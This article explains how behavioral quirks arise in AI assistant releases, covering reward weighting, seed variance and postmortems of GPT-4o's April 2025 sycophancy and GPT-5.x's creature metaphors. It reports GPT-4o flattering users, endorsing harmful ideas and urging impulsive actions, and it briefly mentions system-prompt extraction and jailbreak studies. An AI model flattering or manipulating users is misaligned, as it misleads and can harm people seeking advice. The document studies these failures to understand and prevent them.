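# Behavioral quirks in particular releases of AI assistants: training changes, chance and what postmortems found

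## How an assistant release is made, and two ways a quirk can arise

A behavioral quirk of an AI assistant is a measurable, unintended habit that appears in one release or a few successive ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer).

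A training pipeline is everything a developer chooses about training: the data, the sources of scores and how much each counts, the algorithm, and the order of stages. A run is one execution of the pipeline, or of one of its stages, and produces one model. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes its controlled randomness, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the data. One question about the cause of a quirk is whether it would come back if the developer ran the same pipeline again with a different seed.

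### From a text corpus to a released assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The result, a base model, can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a postmortem, a developer's published account of what went wrong and why, about an April 2025 update that made the model GPT-4o flatter its users. It describes the company's step after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model to imitate chosen example answers. People write some of these examples and existing models write others, so a habit can pass from an old release into a new one.

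Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model writes answers to prompts, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several reward signals. OpenAI's cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (the company's written standard for model behavior), and whether users like them. Some signals are simple checks, such as a program that tests whether the final answer is correct. RL that uses this last kind of check is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Other signals come from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which answers people would prefer or which better fit a written standard.

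Fine-tuning and RL can also alternate. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, with a small round of fine-tuning, then RL, then a larger round of fine-tuning, then RL again, and measured the model after each stage. The last stage raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat answers, from 62.1% to 87.6%, but its score on a mathematics competition only from 78.1% to 79.8%. A single stage can therefore change how a model talks much more than it changes which problems the model can solve.

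OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. For each one, it ran new post-training (the stages after pretraining), and its staff often tested many minor adjustments independently before combining them into a single model. Testing adjustments separately is efficient, but the results apply to the combined model only if the effects simply add up. In its postmortem, OpenAI judged that changes that had each looked beneficial might together have made GPT-4o more prone to flattery.

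A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are the model's weights saved at different points in training. Anthropic saved such checkpoints while training its September 2026 model and by default evaluated the final ones, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The developer then reviews the candidate model. OpenAI's postmortem lists offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experienced staff, safety evaluations, and small A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the candidate. Review can stop a quirk that somebody thought to measure. The creature words got through review because, according to OpenAI, the habit did not show up as a failing evaluation or a jump in a training metric.

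Finally, the developer puts the weights on its servers, usually with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. Behavior can still change at this point. When Anthropic tested its model on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how it handled harmful requests, though the weights were the same.

### The reinforcement learning step in formulas

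Suppose that a pipeline uses $n$ reward signals. For one prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and answer $i$ receives the total reward

$$r_i = w_1 r_{i,1} + w_2 r_{i,2} + \dots + w_n r_{i,n}$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score that signal $k$ gives to answer $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight the developer has put on that signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe such weighting as common practice. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues used two signals with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for the required format.

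The next step turns rewards into a direction for the update. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. The score is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The numerator is the reward for answer $i$ minus the group's average reward, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy. For R1-Zero, the group size $G$ was 16, with 32 questions per step, so each update used 512 answers. OpenAI's postmortem describes the same general process for ChatGPT but doesn't name an algorithm.

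Only the relative weights matter in the formula, because doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator. A signal that gives all $G$ answers the same score has no effect, because it shifts each reward and the mean by the same amount.

An invented example shows how the weights on different rewards can produce a quirk. One answer is correct and blunt, scoring 1 for correctness and 0.2 for user approval. The other is wrong and flattering, scoring 0 and 0.9. If both weights are 1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the blunt answer wins. If the developer raises the weight on approval to 2, the totals become 1.4 and 1.8, and the flattering answer wins. In a group of two answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the winner an advantage of about 0.71 and the loser −0.71, whatever the margin. Liu and colleagues criticize GRPO for this loss of information, and some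 systems, including DeepSeek-V3.2, leave the division out.

Weights are an imprecise control. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective was much easier than another, the model often optimized the easier one regardless of the weights. Even a developer who knows every $w_k$ cannot predict the resulting behavior from the weights alone.

Chance plays a part because the $G$ answers are random samples, and a rare turn of phrase can gain probability directly only when one of them contains it. If that answer happens to score well for an unrelated reason, the update raises the probability of the whole answer, including the phrase. The phrase then appears in more of the later samples, where it can gain again. Another run with different samples might never reinforce the phrase at all.

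### When a difference in rate counts as a quirk

OpenAI called the creature words of GPT-5.1 a "measurable small lexical quirk", and measurement is the place to start. Give two releases the same prompts, count how often each shows the habit, and compare the rates. The habit is a candidate quirk if the rates differ by more than sampling error, the variation that comes from drawing a limited number of answers. For rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ in $m$ independent answers each, the standard error of the difference is

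$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{m}}$$

Suppose a word occurs in 2% of one release's answers and 3% of the next one's. With 200 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so the one-point difference could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers from each, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. It also matters that both releases answer the same prompts. OpenAI's first figures on creature words came from live ChatGPT use, where the mix of questions can change at the same time as the model.

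Sampling error, however, concerns only the two models being compared, not what a second run of either pipeline would have produced. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimated this run-to-run variation for a small fine-tuning project by rerunning one recipe with only the seed changed, and used the resulting spread as a "noise floor" for every other comparison. The spread was roughly twice the error bar usually quoted, and larger than some of the differences the project had been reporting.

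### A changed pipeline or an unusual draw

It helps to think of a pipeline as producing a distribution of models, one for each way the randomness could have gone. Write the measured rate of a habit in release $j$ as

$$\hat{p}_j = \mu_j + d_j + e_j$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average rate over all the models that pipeline $j$ could produce, $d_j$ is the amount by which this particular run departs from that average, and $e_j$ is sampling error. The difference between two successive releases is then

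$$\hat{p}_2 - \hat{p}_1 = (\mu_2 - \mu_1) + (d_2 - d_1) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

Under the first explanation of a quirk, the developer changed the pipeline in a way that shifted the whole distribution, so the difference comes from $\mu_2 - \mu_1$. Most reruns of the new pipeline would show the habit too. Under the second, the pipeline stayed the same, or changed only in ways that do not affect the habit, and this run was an unusual draw. The difference then comes from $d_2 - d_1$, and most reruns would lack the habit. The unusual draw could equally have been the older release, with a rate well below what its pipeline normally gives.

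A training change and chance can both contribute to a quirk. A new reward signal might raise the share of runs that develop a habit from one in a hundred to one in three. The signal would then be a real cause, even though a rerun would probably not develop the habit. If a postmortem finds a reward that favors the habit, that is good evidence that the pipeline contributed, but it doesn't show how many runs with that reward would have developed it.

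Chance alone should also produce some quirks. An assistant has thousands of habits of wording, length and tone. In any training run, a few will land far from their average across runs, and users notice the ones that stand out. Some habits vary more between runs than others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes five fine-tunes of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each on a fresh sample from the same pool of documents. The habit measured was using list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) rather than loops. By the end of training, the five rates were within 4 percentage points of each other. A large jump in such a steady habit would suggest that the cause was the training pipeline rather than chance.

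A single release is one draw, so nobody inside or outside the company can see this spread from it. Asking the released model more questions shrinks $e_j$ but leaves $d_j$ unchanged. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured both kinds of variation in image generators, scored by how closely their pictures statistically match real ones. Across 25 training seeds, with 10 rounds of sampling from each model, retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as resampling did. Taking ten times as many samples from one model would cut the sampling noise by a factor of about three but would not reduce the variation between models.

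### Several pipelines, several seeds each

The test that would separate the explanations is easy to describe. Train several pipelines, for instance with and without a suspected reward signal, run each with several seeds, and measure the habit in every model on the same prompts. If the three sources of variation are independent, the variance of the measured rate across models splits into

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{pipeline}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

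The first term, the pipeline term, is the variance of the pipeline averages $\mu_j$. The second, the seed term, is the variance between runs of one pipeline, and the third is the measurement noise. Repeated sampling from one model estimates the noise. Subtracting that noise from the variance between models that differ only in seed gives the seed term, and the remaining spread between pipeline averages gives the pipeline term. For a particular quirk, a more direct measure is the fraction of reruns that show it under the new pipeline and under the old.

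A fuller version adds a term for the test items. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) studies small RL agents that move through grid-like maps. It separates the effect of the seed, the difficulty of the map, the tendency of a seed to do better on particular maps, and evaluation noise. The same scheme, with prompts in place of maps, would fit an assistant whose odd habit appears only on certain questions.

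Ignoring evaluation noise can make chance in training look larger than it is. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three near-identical RL runs of an 8-billion-parameter model gave scores that differed by several points on some benchmarks, and most of that spread came from evaluation noise. *Why2Speak* (2026) shows the opposite danger, of using too few seeds. It compared two rewards, with three training seeds each, on a behavioral score called the dependence gap. One reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the other gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by about 0.06, while the three runs under the first reward span 0.18. With only one run per reward, either reward could have ranked higher, and even three seeds leave the ranking in doubt.

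Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran nearly the full design on models with 1 billion parameters. They crossed 25 pretraining data recipes with several seeds for pretraining and for the later stages, then measured how often each model complied with prompts written to defeat its safety training. The recipe, the pretraining run and the later seed all contributed to the variance. They also found that repeating a pretraining run with its original seed did not reproduce the original model's behavior, because the seed fixes only the randomness that the developer controls, and small hardware-level differences in calculation still make runs diverge.

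Developers rarely publish such repeats for large models, mainly because of cost. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) states that its experiments did not use multiple seeds for any configuration, for lack of computing power and money, and adds that its evaluation resembles that of influential earlier work. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls varying the seed too expensive at large scale and proposes measuring the fluctuation among a run's last few checkpoints instead. This takes little compute, but those checkpoints share nearly all of their history, so a habit the model picked up early would be present in all of them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) is an exception, reporting three independent runs of one RL recipe and a margin of about 0.02 on the estimate of final performance. That margin describes only performance, however, and two models with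 similar scores can have different habits. OpenAI did not report training the same pipeline a second time in its account of the flattery or in its account of the goblins.

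## Changed reward weights: the flattery of GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a habit researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI attributed the problem mainly to a change in the mix of reward signals used in training. This is the best-documented case of a developer tracing a quirk to reward weights.

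### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, as The Decoder (2025) reported, chief executive Sam Altman said that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

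*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes how GPT-4o told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model uncritically praised both impractical and harmful ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions affirmations that the model wrote for someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

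According to OpenAI, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company treated this as a safety concern because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The wording of the Sunday night patch is known only secondhand. Fortune (2025) reported on system prompts that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted from ChatGPT. The original prompt told the model to match the user's vibe, and the edited one told it to avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery.

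### Two accounts from OpenAI, and one from its employees

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published on April 29, says the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive. It says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of training.

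In a more specific postmortem on May 2, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

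These explanations are compatible, but they predict different results from retraining. If too much short-term feedback was the only cause, retraining without the thumbs signal would have removed the flattery. If a combination of changes caused it, removing any one of them might have been enough or might have had little effect.

It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using these ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. The April 29 account implies that earlier models had already learned from them. The update may have introduced a new reward built from old data, or given more weight to an existing influence.

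Hill and Valentino-DeVries, two reporters who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, write that teams examining the update found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This account is blunter than OpenAI's postmortem but fits it. However, OpenAI has not published the reward weights or the internal analysis.

### How a change in weights flips the preferred answer

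A second invented example shows that a change much smaller than the doubled weight in the first can be enough. Suppose training uses two signals, a primary one and one from user feedback, and the model has written two answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | Primary signal | User feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Let $w$ be the weight on user feedback and $1-w$ the weight on the primary signal, so that the weights sum to 1. The total rewards are

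$$r_{\text{candid}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

$$r_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The totals are equal when $0.2 = 0.7w$, which gives $w = 2/7$, or about 0.286. With a weight of 0.25 on user feedback, the candid answer wins by 0.700 to 0.675. With a weight of 0.30, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. In this example, the change in weight alone makes training favor the flattering answer, since the two answers are the same and neither signal has become worse.

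More generally, let $a$ be the primary signal's margin in favor of candor and $b$ the user signal's margin in favor of flattery. The flattering answer wins when

$$w > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5. Under the formula, the same result could also come about in two other ways. A developer might keep the weights fixed but make the primary reward model worse at distinguishing candor from flattery. If $a$ fell to 0.1, the threshold would drop from 2/7 to 1/6. Or the developer might add a user signal without changing the primary signal's weight. With a weight of 1 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the new one, user feedback has a third of the total weight, which is above 2/7. OpenAI's statement that the changes "weakened the influence" of the primary signal is consistent with all of these possibilities.

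A real model answers millions of prompts, and users do not prefer flattery on all of them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the general problem mathematically. It defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief, and it studies training that maximizes a learned reward while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. For a given prompt, the ideal result of such training is a model that multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the training pressure. Let $g$ be 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for any other. The rate of sycophancy then changes with $\lambda$ as follows:

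$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E[g] = \text{Cov}(g, r) = (1-w)\,\text{Cov}(g, r_{\text{primary}}) + w\,\text{Cov}(g, r_{\text{user}})$$

The covariances describe how each signal's scores vary with sycophancy among the model's own answers. If the two invented answers are equally likely, the covariances are −0.05 for the primary signal and +0.125 for user feedback, and their weighted sum again crosses zero when user feedback has 2/7 of the total weight. The overall push is the average over prompts, so users could dislike flattery on many topics and still push the model toward it, provided the positive covariances outweighed the negative ones.

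A developer can estimate these quantities by grading a sample of answers for sycophancy and comparing the grades with each reward, which requires no retraining. The estimates also help predict whether a rerun would have repeated the quirk. If the weight was far past the threshold, nearly every random seed should have produced a more sycophantic model. If it was close to the threshold, small differences in the sampled answers or the reward model could have determined whether sycophancy increased or decreased.

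### Why review let the update through

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the fullest account of how the company chose this version. Engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, and narrowed them to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in A/B tests of these, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

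None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec had a whole section against it, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as a model mirroring its user, but they were not part of the release process. Its blocking safety evaluations tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users, rather than harm to users who receive bad encouragement. Anthropic, by contrast, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

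The A/B tests could not make up for this gap. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback first among the things such tests measure, and the update had added the same kind of data as a reward. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them. A good result was therefore to be expected if training had overweighted user approval, and was no evidence against that problem. Side-by-side preferences and usage patterns are somewhat different measures, but they also record what users like.

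Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and was excessive in its validation. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that some expert testers had found the behavior slightly off, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees, however, told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By both accounts, experienced staff had doubts, but the numbers were favorable and OpenAI went ahead with the launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

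### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when metrics looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase, improve its offline and A/B tests, check models more closely against the Model Spec, and publish known limitations with each update. In its April 29 account, OpenAI had also promised a choice of default personalities and a way of collecting feedback that gave more weight to long-term satisfaction.

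OpenAI's clearest follow-through was to test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reports scores on conversations that resemble real use. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so it penalized sycophancy directly instead of relying on other signals to restrain it. The lower scores are consistent with that penalty working, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

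In October, OpenAI added an evaluation set on emotional reliance, which the postmortem had named as a research topic not yet built into deployment. It was one of the new evaluation sets the company created for an update to the default model. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the update, which was made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesired responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. By November, users could also choose a personality for ChatGPT.

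Outsiders have less evidence about whether OpenAI kept its promises on internal processes. No public record shows how often a behavioral concern has since blocked a launch. GPT-5.1's habit of using creature words later got through review, though it was far milder than the flattery. On long-term satisfaction, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an October 2025 memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Whether users come back daily is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, but HH had also won on it.

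### How far the published evidence supports the explanation

OpenAI hedged its explanation. It offered an "early assessment" that the changes "may have played a part", and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish results from an ablation (retraining the model with one change removed) or from a second run of the same pipeline.

OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes caused the flattery, so removing one change at a time would not fully identify the cause. Three changes, such as the ones OpenAI named for feedback, memory and data, have eight possible combinations, and testing each with three seeds would take 24 post-training runs. The company might have learned much of the answer by testing only two combinations, the full update with and without the thumbs signal.

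The rollback showed that the problem came from the update and not, for example, from a change in what people were asking. It didn't identify which part of the update was responsible, because it replaced the whole model. Some of the flattery may also have come from the system prompt, since an instruction to match the user's vibe could plausibly encourage agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI as saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and OpenAI reported that editing the prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. That improvement doesn't establish that the prompt was the cause, because a new instruction can also suppress a habit that training produced. OpenAI also wrote in the GPT-5 system card that prompts affect behavior less than post-training does.

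Direct measurements of the April version could have helped, but it was public for only about four days, and later comparisons used other versions. The GPT-5 system card used the most recent GPT-4o as its baseline. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both models in the chat interface and found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. The same study shows that a model's name doesn't reliably identify its version. Its October tests of GPT-5 through the developer interface reversed the pattern another group had found in August, while the results for GPT-4o stayed about the same. A score for a later GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence about the April version.

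### What happens when developers train on user approval

Meta ran an experiment close to the missing ablation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on a user-approval reward during training. The reward came from a model that predicted whether an answer would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

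| Weight on Love | Love reactions, live test | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version received at least a million prompts in the live test. If Meta had chosen a model by Love reactions alone, it would have picked the one with the lowest helpfulness score. The higher weight also made the model's tone more positive and bubbly. With the weight at 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason.

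There was only one run per weight, and three models would fall in the expected order by luck one time in six, so the order alone is weak evidence. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The reward favored this word before the model was trained on that reward. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but they found their reward model poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it would do little to discourage false answers that please the user.

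The experiment also shows how much a model's learned habits depend on when users click. People tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, and Meta's model learned to end conversations, asking about half as many follow-up questions as before. HH had the opposite fault of trying to keep conversations going. Knowing that a model was trained on user approval is therefore not enough to predict a particular quirk.

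*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people's ratings favor flattery, using pairs of answers from three public collections of human preferences. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. However, in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own prompts, the difference was largest, at 23.4 points, when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid and validation could do harm. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena most resembles ChatGPT's thumbs data.

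The same researchers tested whether a reward that leans toward agreement changes a model. They asked a language model to write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, selected because judges applying them tended to favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained a small Llama model with GRPO on a rubric that emphasized it and another on a rubric that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the emphasized rubrics and 36.93% with the opposing ones. This gap of 2.95 points is small, but it had grown from 0.34 points at step 10, and the emphasized rubric produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs. If chance decided each pair independently, that would happen about once in a million tries. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. Each rubric had only one training run,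 so the gap for any single value remains uncertain, though the consistency across pairs partly makes up for this.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that memory had a larger effect than OpenAI's postmortem suggested. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The profiles were synthetic and fuller than what an assistant might remember, so the figures are not estimates for ChatGPT. They suggest, however, that the same model could flatter some users much more than others.

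Two other studies weaken the idea that user approval is the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference alignment, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Preference alignment raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during a later stage of RL with verifiable rewards.

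This result is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because Yang and colleagues asked where a model's overall level of sycophancy comes from, whereas the postmortem tried to explain a jump between two updates. Fine-tuning could account for a high level in both versions, but only something that changed between them can account for the jump. The result does make the fresher data, one of OpenAI's less discussed changes, a more plausible cause. If that data included new fine-tuning examples, it could have added to the flattery even without the thumbs signal.

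The other study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), tested whether people want a flattering assistant at all. In it, 1,500 participants made decisions with either a standard chatbot or one whose prompt made it more sycophantic. They found the sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also compared 54 other models and saw no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time. The participants worked on defined problems, such as dividing a portfolio, while many ChatGPT conversations are more personal. Still, their preference for the standard chatbot fits the public reaction to HH better than it fits the A/B results. Users give a thumbs-up to a single answer, and someone can like that answer but tire of the same tone after a few days.

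### Would another run have flattered users too?

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored GG, the update from late March, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If the flattery were just chance, two flattering releases in a row would be less likely than one. But the releases are not independent, because successive updates may share a pretrained base model and the newer one may learn from answers that the older one wrote. If the new thumbs signal first entered training in April, it can explain the increase in flattery from GG to HH but not the flattery already present in GG.

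OpenAI's method of choosing a release could have made chance more important. HH was the winner among several candidates, and a winner usually owes part of its lead to luck. If the sources of variation are independent and roughly normal, then

$$\text{expected lead on a rerun} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pipeline}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{pipeline}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} \times \text{observed lead}$$

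where the lead is how far the winner's user approval exceeded the average candidate's. Suppose, as an invented case, that differences in recipe account for 60% of the variance and HH led by 5 points. Another run of its recipe would then lead by 3 points on average. To the extent that flattery earned the approval, the rerun would also be somewhat less flattering than HH.

Even so, another run would probably have been sycophantic to some degree, since GG already was and the new signal was known to push in that direction. Whether it would have been bad enough to force a rollback is much less certain. The candidates rejected in favor of HH could help answer this. Their recipes differed only slightly from HH's, so if most of them flattered users nearly as much, the particular seed behind HH mattered little.

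## A reward for one persona that spread: creature words in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After the flattery of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities for ChatGPT. Training for one of them, Nerdy, led to the creature metaphors that appeared in the company's models from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Mother Jones (2026) listed phrases that users had reported, including "ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI traced the metaphors to a reward that applied only under the Nerdy system prompt. The metaphors then spread to answers without that prompt and into a later model's training data.

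### From a word count to a persona

OpenAI first counted the creature words after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The complaints led OpenAI to check the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

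The company gave percentages without the underlying rates and did not say whether it counted mentions per answer or per word. In their review *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that these counts measure different things, since a longer answer has more room for any given word.

A few months later, users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at which personality users had selected. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. If $N$ is the total number of responses and $M$ the total number of mentions, the rate under Nerdy divided by the rate everywhere else is

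$$\frac{0.667M/0.025N}{0.333M/0.975N} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

So if each mention came from a different response, a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other to contain the word. The ratio was lower if Nerdy responses tended to repeat it.

A playful prompt could produce some of this gap without any special training, but probably not most of it. PC Gamer, citing an OpenAI chart, reported that use of "goblin" rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. It gave a rise of 64% for the default personality, but a blog read the chart as showing a fall of 3.2%. *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* (Kerns, 2026) reported a nearly 40-fold rise for ChatGPT in general, but that figure applies only to Nerdy.

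Dividing the later ratio of 78 by the growth under Nerdy, then multiplying by the growth under the default personality, gives an estimated ratio of about 3 for GPT-5.2, or about 2 with the blog's figure. This assumes that the default personality represents all non-Nerdy use. Unless OpenAI rewrote the Nerdy prompt between the two releases, training must have raised the ratio from 2 or 3 to 78.

### Comparing rewards for the same task

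RL leaves a record of several scored answers to each task, which is useful for this kind of investigation. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The task has to be the same because otherwise a reward that gave high scores to fantasy stories would seem to favor goblins.

For a given reward signal, the quantity of interest is the uplift:

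$$U = E[r \mid \text{word}] - E[r \mid \text{no word}]$$

where $r$ is the reward and both averages come from answers to the same task. One signal stood out, the reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the reward had no bias for or against the words and each dataset were a fair coin toss, 16 or more would be positive about 1.3% of the time. With 42 datasets and the same percentage, the probability would be below 0.1%. The traffic data had already pointed to Nerdy, so the audit was closer to a test of one candidate than to an open search. If OpenAI had instead searched through dozens of signals and reported the most lopsided one, the result with 21 datasets would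 be weak evidence.

Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward, which was meant to encourage playfulness, may have favored that playfulness rather than the word itself. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reported no such test. The distinction has little effect on whether the habit would grow, because RL reinforces whole answers, but it matters more for explaining why this word became the habit.

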